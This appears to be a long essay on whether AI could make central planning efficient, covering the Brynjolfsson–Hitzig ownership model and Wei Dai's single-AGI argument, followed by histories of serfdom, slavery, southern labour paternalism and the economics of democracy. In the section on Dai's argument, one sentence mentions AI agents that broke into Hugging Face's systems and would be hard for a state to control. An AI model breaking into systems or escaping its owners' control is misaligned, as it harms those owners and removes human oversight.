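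Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. They argue that AI this capable would make it efficient to move ownership and decisions from people on the spot to a headquarters. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig was affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI when she presented the work.

### Who should own the café

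Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. Before the cafés earn anything, all three decide how much effort to put in, for example into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so they bargain over the profits afterwards. A manager who owns the café can threaten to run it alone, so has more reason to make it good.

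The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the value of a manager's extra effort when headquarters can direct both cafés together, divided by its value when headquarters can direct only that manager's café. It is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the value of the extra effort when the manager works alone, as a share of its value with headquarters' help. It lies between 0 and 1.

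Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $60 when the manager works with headquarters and one café. The model divides profits by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. The manager's reward for the hour therefore includes a sixth of what the hour adds when the manager works with headquarters, half of what it adds when the manager works alone, and a third of what it adds when all three parties cooperate. The last part is the same whoever owns the cafés.

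If α is 0.3, a manager who owns the café gets $60/6 from the partnership and half of $18 from the ability to work alone, or $19 in total. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to fall back on, but coordination multiplies the first part by λ. With λ at 2, the manager gets $20. Central ownership gives managers more reason to work whenever

λ > 1 + 3α,

which in this case means a λ above 1.9. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall.

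Now suppose each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, which the manager cannot pass on. If headquarters works with only one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, so the gain from coordination disappears. The manager's reward for the hour is $10 under central ownership and still $19 under local ownership, while headquarters has the same incentives either way. Local ownership is then better however large λ is, which is Hayek's argument in the form of a model.

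If AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, the first calculation applies again, and a λ above 1 + 3α favours central ownership. An organisation needs its knowledge and its decisions in the same place. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people who had the knowledge, but AI may allow the knowledge to be moved instead. Hayek's shipping agent had to be on the spot to know which ships would leave half empty, but a large company's computers can now often show this to headquarters.

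People disagree about how much knowledge AI can move. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, describes a bank manager who senses that a borrower is in trouble but cannot list the signs. It concedes that the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory cannot teach, and that cars now drive themselves. But it argues that understanding people takes years of shared experience and a personal stake in the result. The bank, however, only needs to know who will repay. It could compare a model's predictions with the manager's on the same loans, and keep the manager only if the manager's were more accurate.

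Knowledge can also move away from headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb points out that a café chain's headquarters has much of the tacit knowledge, such as how to market the brand and manage suppliers, while the franchise manual already sets out many local routines. With AI, an independent café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but expect coordination to favour the centre in industries where businesses depend heavily on each other. They do not estimate λ or α for any industry, so we cannot use the model to identify those industries.

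### How much headquarters can process

Even if all the knowledge could reach headquarters, someone there would have to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and assume that headquarters can process only K of their N cafés. It achieves the gain from coordination only in those K. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

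With ten cafés and an α of 0.3, the threshold falls as headquarters processes more of them:

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 2.28 |
| 7 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1.37 |

If λ is 2, the condition fails when headquarters can process six cafés and holds when it can process seven. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, for central ownership to be better. With K at 5, central ownership could still be better if headquarters' own effort mattered much more than the managers'. We therefore cannot conclude that ownership should switch from local to central at exactly seven cafés.

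The condition is hard to meet for a whole economy. With the same α and λ, headquarters would have to process about 650 of 1,000 businesses, or 6.5 million of 10 million. The model also uses the same λ for every combination of businesses, although a bakery probably gains more from coordinating with its flour mill than with a dentist.

Goldfarb doubts that this model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. The parties in the model choose the owner together and divide a surplus whose value is known, whereas a planner who had abolished markets would first have to work out what the surplus was worth. The model is therefore more informative about café chains than about state planning.

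### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest examples come from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to instruct shop managers on when to mix dough, what to bake, and when to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite. By 1991 a system generated each shop's orders automatically, and central managers decided what every shop would stock.

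Over the same decades, single-shop firms' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the four-firm share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

Almost all of this happened before modern AI, so it is evidence about databases, satellites and ordinary software. The one case where a language model ran a business is Anthropic's Project Vend, a small shop that failed to make a profit in 2025. Later models may well do better, but running a shop is a much smaller task than planning an economy.

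Market shares also do not show where firms make their decisions. A chain with 40 per cent of sales could let its local managers choose the stock, and a hundred small chains could each decide everything centrally. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence because we know what their managers could no longer decide, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose them as striking cases. They suggest testing this more directly by checking whether firms that adopt AI then move decisions to the centre.

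### Wei Dai's argument for a single system

Lack of knowledge is only one limit on large organisations. Their members also want different things, so they hide information, compete for budgets and need supervision. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, could remove most of these problems. If all of a company's workers were copies of one AGI that faithfully served the chief executive, they could rely on each other to tell the truth.

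A merger between monopolies shows what such a company could gain. Suppose a ton of steel costs $400 to make, but a monopoly sells it for $700. A carmaker will not buy a ton for a use worth $600, even though the steel costs only $400 to make. If one company owned both businesses, the steelworks could charge the car factory $400, and the factory would use the steel. In a company of people, the steelworks' managers might exaggerate their costs to get a bigger budget, but copies with the same goal would have no reason to.

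Dai concluded that, if output were all that mattered, copies of one AGI might as well control everything. Some countries might foresee this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under a single AGI. They could then out-compete countries that refused. But Dai noted that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to beat markets, and called this a warning against using theory to predict the future.

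The argument depends on the copies sharing their owner's goals as well as each other's. If a state were run by agents like those that broke into Hugging Face's systems, the agents would coordinate with each other, but the state would still have trouble controlling them.

In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised another difficulty. Shah had found large companies hard to run because their plans were too complicated for anyone to follow, and argued that shared goals would not fix that. Dai replied that the divisions could act like separate companies, with the centre stepping in only where coordination brought an unusual gain. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. But Dai's solution makes the single system look much more like a market, although it still has one owner.

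### Wants that people discover by choosing

A planner who knew everything people can say about what they want might still be wrong, because people discover some of what they want only when they choose. The Cosmos essay gives the example of the Walkman, Sony's portable tape player. Surveys had found no demand for a player that could not record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 against the objections of the rest of the company, and people discovered that they wanted music wherever they went.

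The economist Sebastian Galiani makes the same point about producers in *AI at Your Side*. When a shopkeeper notices a shift in demand, or an engineer improvises a substitute for a missing part, the knowledge exists only because that person was doing the work. More computing power does not help a planner collect that knowledge before the work is done.

This is a strong objection to planning from a database, but a weaker one against central ownership. An AI planner could also make 10,000 Walkmans, offer them for sale and see who bought them. Morita worked inside a large company and overruled its doubters, so the story is partly about what someone with central authority can do. The planner would need to let people refuse the product and spend their money on something else; otherwise their choices would reveal very little.

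Economists of the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek, doubt that an AI would think of the Walkman. In a Mises Institute lecture (July 2026), a speaker argued that an AI has only "derived judgment", meaning it can carry out tasks for an entrepreneur but cannot decide to become one. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, similarly argues that abolishing the market would remove entrepreneurs whom AI could not recreate. But if an AI did propose a product that people bought, they would benefit whether or not its judgment was derived. The AI would still have no money of its own to lose, which affects how carefully someone has to supervise its bets.

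### Prices and honest answers

Mises's followers think the discussion of knowledge misses his point. A reply from the Property and Freedom Society (2026) compares Amazon, which plans successfully for a vast number of workers, suppliers and customers, with Soviet-era Estonia, where socialism failed with far fewer people. The Society argues that Amazon succeeds because it and everyone it deals with own property and can calculate profit and loss. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) makes the more general argument that planning inside a firm works only because markets outside it supply prices.

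This is the best answer to anyone who takes Walmart as proof that a state could plan an economy. Walmart can tell whether its central system for choosing stock is worthwhile by comparing the savings with the market price of the computers and lorries. An AI that planned one country's economy could still look up prices abroad, but one that planned the whole world's would have no market prices to copy. It would have to calculate values for scarce goods itself or let its copies trade, as in Lange's proposal. Neither is clearly impossible for a very capable AI, but the success of firms that use market prices is not evidence that either would work.

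One experiment suggests that AI agents need prices too. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, published on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated market by Imas and Krishnan in which AI agents acted for shoppers and service providers. The economist Lynne Kiesling reports in Knowledge Problem's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* that welfare fell by 88 per cent when everyone used an agent, because the agents caused congestion. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. However, these agents served different people, so the result does not show that Dai's copies, which would share one goal, would need prices.

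People would still have their own goals under Dai's system, and they would not always answer its questions honestly. Suppose a state has one spare generator, worth $90,000 to a hospital and $60,000 to a factory. If the generator is free, each manager has a reason to claim it is worth a million dollars. The planner could instead charge the winner the amount the loser said it was worth. The hospital would then pay $60,000 and still gain $30,000. The factory could win only by paying $90,000 for something worth $60,000 to it, so neither manager gains by lying.

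Economists call such rules Groves mechanisms. A planner can sometimes use them to get honest reports, but only by charging what amounts to a price, and only if the hospital and factory have budgets they care about saving. AI could also check reports against other evidence, such as how often the hospital's lights go out. That would make some lies harder, but checking reports about what people enjoy or how hard they find their work would require a great deal of surveillance.

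Simulations that compare planning with markets can easily mislead. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 industries. A score for unmet needs, inequality, corruption and other harms averaged 0.10 under the planner, against 0.31 and 0.27 under the markets. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The planner uses a full table of what each industry needs from the others, while the market's firms do not. In a typical simulated economy, 41 per cent of industries have no firm. The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero and does not let anyone invent new products.

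These objections count most against abolishing markets altogether. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay points out that society could become much more centralised without going that far. In a human body, cells do most of the work, but the body is still far more centralised than an ant colony. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is mainly about this kind of change.

### Complexity and delay

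AI may also make the economy harder to plan, as flexible production did, if businesses use it to design more products and revise them more often. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. If AI doubles both the number of businesses headquarters can process, from 5 to 10, and the total number of businesses, from 10 to 20, the threshold for λ falls only from 2.73 to 2.66 when α is 0.3. The share of the economy that headquarters can process is what matters in the model, and nobody knows whether AI would raise or lower it.

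People also respond to plans. An article on Mises Wire cites the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that past patterns are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because the policy changes what people expect. If a planner announces that coffee will be scarce next month, for example, people will buy it now. But companies in a market face the same problem, and an AI planner that tracked shop sales could revise its forecast the same day.

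*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's doubt that AI can ever predict complex systems, in which the parts influence one another. He seems right about many events, such as which song will become a hit. His argument shows that any economy needs a way to recover from wrong guesses, but not that planners would do worse than entrepreneurs, who cannot predict these events either.

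A more formal argument has the same limitation. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible economy and policy goal, whether some allocation would achieve the goal. But a planner only needs good answers for one actual economy. Similarly, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running, though programmers can prove the answer for many particular programs.

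Communication delay is a reason to make some decisions locally, but not a reason for different people to own the assets. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world by optical cable, which is far too slow for trading on a stock exchange but fast enough for restocking shops. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. Even with delays that long, a copy of the central AI could make the decisions locally.

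### Independent experiments and shared errors

Markets let people with different opinions try different things. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 10 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. If ten companies each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If ten copies of one AI all try the same approach, the chance is only 10 per cent. A planner could order the copies to try different things, but it would have to keep funding ideas it thought were wrong. In a market, people who disagree with the majority can pay for their own experiments.

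Shah made the related point to Dai that competition between companies shows which methods work, because customers can leave the worse companies. Dai answered that a single system could keep separate accounts for each division and close those that lost money. This would work where several divisions did the same job. If each division had become a monopoly, as Shah expected, a loss would show that something was wrong, but no rival division could take over.

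Copies of a model also share its mistakes. If one model underestimates the danger of a food additive, every inspector based on that model may approve it. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 statement from an AI company, warns that AI developers use each model to help train the next, which passes on the same traits. Thinking Machines concludes from Hayek's argument that AI should be as widely distributed as knowledge is. The company also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its business is helping customers adapt models to their own needs. DBx (2026), writing on the blog Café Hayek, quoted the statement and added that AI could replace markets no better than an abacus could, but gave no further argument.

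Private companies may not judge independently either. If most of them rent the same two or three models, their errors will be almost as closely linked as those of a planner running copies of one model, and the market will lose part of its advantage. Goldfarb expects competition between AI developers and open models to spread the technology widely, but that would help only if different models made different mistakes.

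The damage from a failed experiment also depends on its size. An entrepreneur who is wrong loses some capital, while a country that gives up its markets risks most of its income and cannot easily restore them. Czech industry took well over a decade to recover from the opposite change, from planning to markets, even though its firms could learn from neighbouring market economies. A government could limit the risk by starting with one industry, such as electricity, and keeping markets everywhere else. But such a trial would use prices from the rest of the economy, so its success would not show that the AI could work without those prices.

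### Abuse of power

A single system would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Someone who offends an employer in a market economy can look for another, but would have nowhere else to go if one AI assigned every job and home. Shah thought the main danger in Dai's scenario was a government that its people could no longer control. He was less worried about companies, because existing laws limit their power. Dai expected those laws to weaken, since they exist partly because large monopolies are inefficient, and AI would reduce that inefficiency.

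Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share part of this concern. They note that large firms can pay for more lobbying, and that firms whose AI answers people's questions influence what they know about politics. In an email reproduced in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026), Brynjolfsson wrote that "the risk of extreme concentration — both economic and political — is very real". Their model leaves out this risk because it compares only the total surplus under each kind of ownership.

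Voters might accept a somewhat less productive economy to avoid depending on one owner. Laws can support that choice by blocking mergers, letting people take their data to a competitor, or requiring human decisions in courts and hospitals. They would be easiest to pass while many firms and people still had the means to oppose a single system. A government that already controlled every job and home could punish anyone who campaigned for such laws.

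## Labour-saving machines and the institutions of dependent labour

Workers who can leave for another employer have some bargaining power, and many societies have used law to take it away. Serfdom tied peasants to an estate, slavery made people property, and later laws punished workers for having no job. Landowners gain more from such laws when they need labour more, and machines can increase that need as well as reduce it.

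### Free land and forced labour

*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) explains why plentiful land can lead to forced labour. Suppose a family can take up free land and grow ten sacks of grain a year. Anyone who wants to hire the family must offer at least ten sacks, which leaves no profit. If the government gives all the land to a few owners, they still compete for workers. An owner who pays five sacks loses families to one who pays six, and the bidding continues until pay is close to ten. But if families are not allowed to leave, an owner can let each one keep five sacks and take the other five.

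Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can. His main example was Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars and paid many of its soldiers with land, because taxes did not bring in enough. The conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and peasants left the central estates for it. The greatest landowners could outbid the soldiers for the remaining workers, so they favoured free movement. But the government gradually restricted it, and the peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs a century later.

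The American North also had plenty of land, but it became a region of family farms. Free land therefore leads to serfdom only where a government is willing to enforce it, and Domar's model does not explain when governments will. Domar also admitted that the model did not fit England after the Black Death of 1348, when labour became scarce but serfdom did not return. Perhaps the estates that had lost the most workers wanted to attract other estates' peasants, so landowners could not agree on a law against moving. Klein and Ogilvie later tested the model on Bohemia and found that economic conditions helped shape serfdom, alongside politics.

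Forced labour can also end without reform. As the population grows and land runs short, an extra worker adds less to the harvest, and free workers' wages fall towards the bare cost of living. Owners have to feed their serfs, so hiring a free worker then costs little more than keeping a serf. Domar wrote that serfs and slaves at that point "become free provided they stay poor".

### The cotton gin

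Many people assumed that technical progress would end slavery, because free workers have more reason to work well. Domar showed that this does not follow. Let P be what a worker produces in a year and W what the worker costs, with f for a free worker and s for a slave. An owner who cares only about profit will refuse to free slaves unless

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s.

Suppose a free worker produces $200 and costs $120, while a slave produces $150 and costs $40. The free worker produces $50 more but costs $80 more, so the owner keeps the slave. Then a new technique raises the free worker's output to $300 and the slave's to $240. Competition between employers raises the free wage to $180, but the slave still costs $40. The free worker now produces $60 more but costs $140 more. The technique has given the owner a stronger reason to keep the slave, even though it has made free labour more productive.

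The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made field labour more valuable. The variety of cotton that grew best in most of the South had seeds that stuck to the fibre, and a worker could clean only about one pound a day by hand. With a gin, one worker could clean about fifty pounds a day. Cleaning no longer limited how much cotton a plantation could sell, but people still had to plant, weed and pick the cotton by hand.

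The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. The gin was one reason, and growing demand for cotton from British mills was another. Domar judged that the gin had made slavery much more profitable. He noted that American planters probably used better methods and more capital than Russian landlords, but defended slavery with much greater zeal. The new technology made slavery work better for the owners, but it meant more years of forced work for the people they owned and, for many, sale to the new cotton lands further west.

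### Protection in exchange for loyalty

Planters still needed many workers after emancipation. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) describes how southern states tried to keep Black workers in place. By 1900 most of these states had effectively taken away Black citizens' right to vote. Some laws barred planters from hiring each other's workers, and others made it a crime to have neither a job nor a home.

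Planters also used rewards. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten contract in which workers exchanged loyal service for goods and help. According to the 1996 version, landlords provided credit, housing, medical care, support in old age and, most importantly, protection from violence. A worker who left or was caught shirking lost all of this as well as the wage, so landlords could spend less on supervising workers and finding replacements.

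A federal pension would have weakened this hold. Suppose a landlord's help was worth $60 a year to a worker. If the government gave everyone $40 of the same help, the worker would lose only $20 by leaving.

The word "contract" makes the arrangement sound fairer than it was, because part of what workers received was protection from a danger that their landlords helped to maintain. Alston and Ferrie note in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985) that this protection was valuable because the courts and police did not protect Black people, and that planters helped to keep it that way. Hornbeck and Naidu quote anthropologists who found that tenants chose between landlords partly by their reputation for violence, while threats of violence remained one of the planters' basic means of control.

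### Southern votes on federal welfare

Alston and Ferrie argue that planters' representatives resisted federal welfare to protect this system. The Democratic Party faced little competition in the South, so its members of Congress often served for decades. Congress gave committee chairs to its longest-serving members, which let southerners block many bills.

| Date | Measure | Effect on farm workers |
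|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Social Security Act | Left them out of old-age and unemployment insurance |
| 1938 | Fair Labor Standards Act | Left them out of the minimum wage |
| 1942–64 | Bracero programme | Brought in temporary workers, mostly from Mexico |
| 1943 | Cuts to the Farm Security Administration | Reduced help for poor tenants |
| 1950, 1954, 1956 | Social Security amendments | Brought them into Social Security |
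| 1964 | Food Stamp Act and Economic Opportunity Act | Expanded aid to the poor, including those outside farming |

Southern politicians welcomed federal spending through the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, which paid farmers to limit their crops and left much of the control to local landowners. They turned against the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to tenants, set up cooperatives and sought standard terms for tenancies. The historian J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing Alston and Ferrie's book for the Independent Institute, agrees that the opposition to the Farm Security Administration fits their theory well, because the agency threatened landlords' hold over tenants without directly raising wages.

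The exclusions of the 1930s are harder to interpret. Congress recorded no votes on whether Social Security should cover farm workers. Officials worried about collecting contributions from scattered employers, and *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers* (2010) rejects racial bias as the explanation. On collection, Alston and Ferrie reply that workers could have kept stamps in a book, as Britain arranged for its farm workers in 1936. Linder (*Farm Workers and the Fair Labor Standards Act*, 1987) found almost no direct record of why the 1938 law excluded farm workers, but President Roosevelt had compromised with southern congressmen on earlier New Deal bills.

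State welfare was more directly linked to field work. After 1934, Louisiana and Georgia refused aid to families with children aged seven or older whenever officials thought the mother could find field work. Southern states had also paid less in Mothers' Aid, an allowance for poor mothers. In 1934 those that offered it paid an average of $19.68 per recipient, against $25.82 elsewhere. Southern states were also poorer, so the gap alone is weak evidence of their motives.

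Kousser doubts that paternalism is needed to explain all this. Planters may simply have wanted cheap labour, and nobody knows how many workers received generous help from their landlords. California's large farms offered migrant workers little such help, but their owners fought government interference just as hard. Southern support for the bracero programme fits either motive. Few braceros went to any southern state except Texas and Arkansas, but those working elsewhere made it harder for southern workers to find jobs outside the region.

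### Whether the institution delayed the machine

In 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a machine that pulled cotton from the plant with wet, rotating, barbed spindles. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) gives the dates of the machine's spread.

| Region | Machines pick 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| West (such as California) | 1951 | 11 |
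| Delta states (such as Mississippi) | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast (such as Alabama) | 1960 | 9 |

The owners of one plantation in Wilson, Arkansas, told Alston and Ferrie that they had mechanised almost entirely within a year in the early 1960s, and that their workforce fell from 10,000 to 100.

The southern labour system may have held back the mechanical picker, which makes it harder to treat the picker as the cause and the end of paternalism as the effect. Whatley (1987), in *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization*, blames the hiring of workers for a whole year. Suppose a plantation needs ten workers in spring and thirty at harvest. If it keeps all thirty from January to be sure of them in autumn, a tractor that replaces five spring workers saves it nothing. Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, argues that higher labour costs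 also encouraged inventors less than usual, because planters responded by creating small tenancies instead of buying machines.

International Harvester's engineers had been discussing picking machines since 1906, and experiments in 1928 went well. Then the Depression cut the average cost of hand picking from $16.29 a bale in 1925–30 to $7.29 in 1930–40. Whatley assumes a machine that cost $1,500, lasted ten years and cost $5 a bale to run. With interest at 6 per cent, such a machine would have paid for itself at about 18 bales a year before wages fell, but only at about 89 bales a year afterwards. Low wages could therefore have delayed the picker even without yearly contracts. Alston and Ferrie attribute most of the delay to the difficulty of copying the movements of a human hand.

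According to Heinicke and Grove, southern institutions did little to slow adoption of the mechanical cotton picker once it was on sale. The Delta adopted it only two years after the West, and the Southeast seven years after the Delta, although the Delta and the Southeast had similar customs and schooling. Adults in Louisiana and South Carolina had the same median schooling in 1950, 7.6 years, but Louisiana reached 10 per cent adoption a decade earlier. Yields explain the difference better, because a heavier crop spreads the cost of the machine over more cotton. South Carolina's yields in the late 1950s, just before it adopted the picker, were close to Louisiana's in the early 1950s.

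The comparison depends on the threshold used for adoption. If adoption starts at 20 per cent of the crop instead of 10, the Delta was four years behind the West and the Southeast four years behind the Delta. Better schooling may also have helped the West to adopt early, though the estimates of that effect are unstable. Heinicke and Grove accept that southern institutions may have delayed the machine's invention, so their account is compatible with Whatley's. A planter who had no reason to pay for years of experiments could still buy a finished machine that cut costs.

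The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides a clearer test of how planters responded to losing workers. It drove many Black families into relief camps, which local planters in effect controlled. Camp officials issued passes so that workers could return to the plantations that asked for them, and guards beat people who tried to escape. Many families left for northern cities anyway. Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with similar ones nearby and found that the Black share of the population in the flooded counties fell by 14 per cent relative to the others between 1920 and 1930. By 1940 the flooded counties had substantially more farm machinery than the others, and their farms later grew larger.

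Counties near other large southern rivers, which had not flooded in this way, showed no similar changes. Land values in the flooded counties did not jump either, so the owners had apparently not been missing an obvious chance to profit from machines. They mechanised because they had lost the workers they preferred to keep. This is good evidence that the labour system held back mechanisation and that migration caused part of the shift to machines.

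### Machines, migration and farm programmes

*Better Opportunities or Worse* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) reports that pay for picking cotton fell by 31 per cent in real terms between 1949 and 1964. This suggests that machines pushed workers out of the cotton fields more than better jobs drew them away. If better jobs had been the main cause, pickers should have become scarce and their pay should have risen. An earlier study by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev instead attributed 79 per cent of the fall in hand picking to higher wages in industry and 21 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting.

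They re-estimated the causes with data from twelve states and better measures of cost. Cheaper machine harvesting explained about half or more of the decline in three of the four versions of the estimate. In the fourth, which assumes that growers' demand for pickers does not depend on yields, it explained only 10 per cent. Higher wages outside farming explained at most 26 per cent, and falling cotton prices also contributed.

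Federal payments, like machines, could reduce planters' need for labour. The Soil Bank paid farmers to take land out of cotton in 1956–58 and again in 1964. In 1958 farmers withdrew 4.9 million acres, or 29 per cent of the 1956 cotton area. Hand picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual in the years when the programme ran.

### Civil rights and the end of paternalism

Alston and Ferrie (1999) conclude that by the early 1960s machines had reduced planters' desire to fight federal welfare. The dates of the laws only partly support this. Congress brought farm workers into Social Security between 1950 and 1956, before machines harvested even 10 per cent of the crop anywhere in the Southeast. The laws of 1964 fit better, since most of the displacement in the South came after 1959, according to Heinicke and Grove. Planters also had a new reason to accept such laws, because public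 aid could relieve them of supporting old and unemployed workers.

But the southern electorate was also changing. Kousser notes that nearly 40 per cent of Black adults in the South had registered to vote even before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, while cities and suburbs were growing and the Democrats' hold was weakening. A sharper test would compare members of Congress from districts that mechanised at different times. If mechanisation was decisive, members from the Delta should have dropped their opposition to welfare before members from Alabama and Georgia, after allowing for changes in the electorate.

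Civil rights law would have weakened paternalism even without machines, because workers protected by law had less need of a landlord's protection. Grove and Heinicke think mechanisation also gave southern interests less reason to block civil rights. That may be true of some planters, but southern senators still held up the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for about two months. According to Jerome's *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (2020), some reformers in the Mississippi Delta promoted mechanisation in the hope of preserving segregation. White leaders did not become willing to treat Black workers as equals when they lost the economic reason for controlling them.

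Paternalism had harmed many workers for decades, but it persisted while planters still gained from it. When planters needed fewer workers, they could give it up with little loss to themselves, whether or not the workers had anywhere else to go. Public money had helped planters mechanize. In 1946 Congress funded research to adapt cotton plants and growing methods to the mechanical picker, and farm agencies taught growers the new methods. Proposals to help displaced farm workers retrain or move failed. Grove and Heinicke note that parts of the old cotton belt were still among the poorest rural areas in the country in 2003.

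## Democracy and taxation when labour is less needed

Once machines could pick cotton, southern landlords had little reason to keep protecting their workers. Some writers fear that governments could treat their citizens the same way. They argue that governments provide votes, schools and pensions largely because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and that AI could end this need. People with the power to abolish elections would then have less to lose by doing so, even though elections might still serve voters as well as before.

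### The argument step by step

States have existed for about five thousand years, and most of them have been dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the past two centuries, as industry also spread. The argument for why this happened assumes that rulers and the rich share power only when refusing would leave them worse off.

Industrialisation made refusing to share power more dangerous, because workers gathered in cities, could stop production by striking, and filled the armies. It also meant the wealthy had less to lose by sharing power, because voters can divide up a landed estate more easily than a factory, and a factory owner can threaten to invest elsewhere. Employers also benefit from the schools that voters want.

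In the next step of the argument, AI and robots do nearly all work, including policing and fighting. Strikes and refusals to serve would then achieve nothing, and educating everyone would no longer raise profits. Sharing power would also cost the rich more, because most people would depend on public payments and have reason to vote for larger ones. We can conclude from this that democracy will decline only if we also assume that people who no longer need voters will be willing and able to take away existing voting rights.

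*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning from elections to the economy and other systems that people now influence. It argues that people could lose that influence through ordinary incentives, without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Drago and Laine, compares AI to oil. Governments funded by oil often neglect their people, and a government funded by AI might do the same. Among other remedies, Drago and Laine recommend making institutions more democratic as AI grows more powerful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

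### Industry, revolution and the vote

In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) argues that industry helped democracy only when it needed semi-skilled workers. The first factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled labour. In Britain, labour's share of national income fell from around 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845, and the rich expected poor voters to tax away their wealth. Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Wages rose, incomes became more equal, and universal suffrage looked less threatening to the rich. Since the 1980s, computers have replaced many of these semi-skilled workers and raised demand for highly skilled ones.

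Boix tests this account on data from around the world for 1900 to 2017. Democracy was more common in richer and more equal countries, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. The rich dictatorships were mainly oil exporters. But elected governments also redistribute income, so democracy may have caused some of the equality.

The American South is a difficult case for any theory that people have political power because their labour is needed. Broadstreet's *Technological shocks and democratic politics* notes that well-paid factory work and Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation, had their heyday at the same time. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting even while planters depended on their labour.

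Britain also extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, before the assembly line. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, attribute these reforms to the fear of revolution. Their theory is meant to explain why an elite would give up power when it could pay the poor to stay calm instead.

Suppose a poor household would gain $100 a year from redistribution, but the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten. An elite that keeps power will pay only in those years, so the household can expect an average of $10 a year. It would rather have a revolution if that would bring it $60 a year, after allowing for the destruction. But it would prefer the vote to either, because voters can set taxes every year and collect the full $100. The elite extends the vote because it would lose everything in a revolution.

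If the poor could threaten revolution in nine years out of ten, the payments would average $90 and the elite could keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, created a welfare state without full democracy. Automated policing could also let an elite keep power by making revolution less rewarding. If a revolution would bring the household only $5 a year, payments averaging $10 would be more than enough to prevent one.

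The British record fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Redistribution followed the reforms. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900, and taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, partly because of the First World War.

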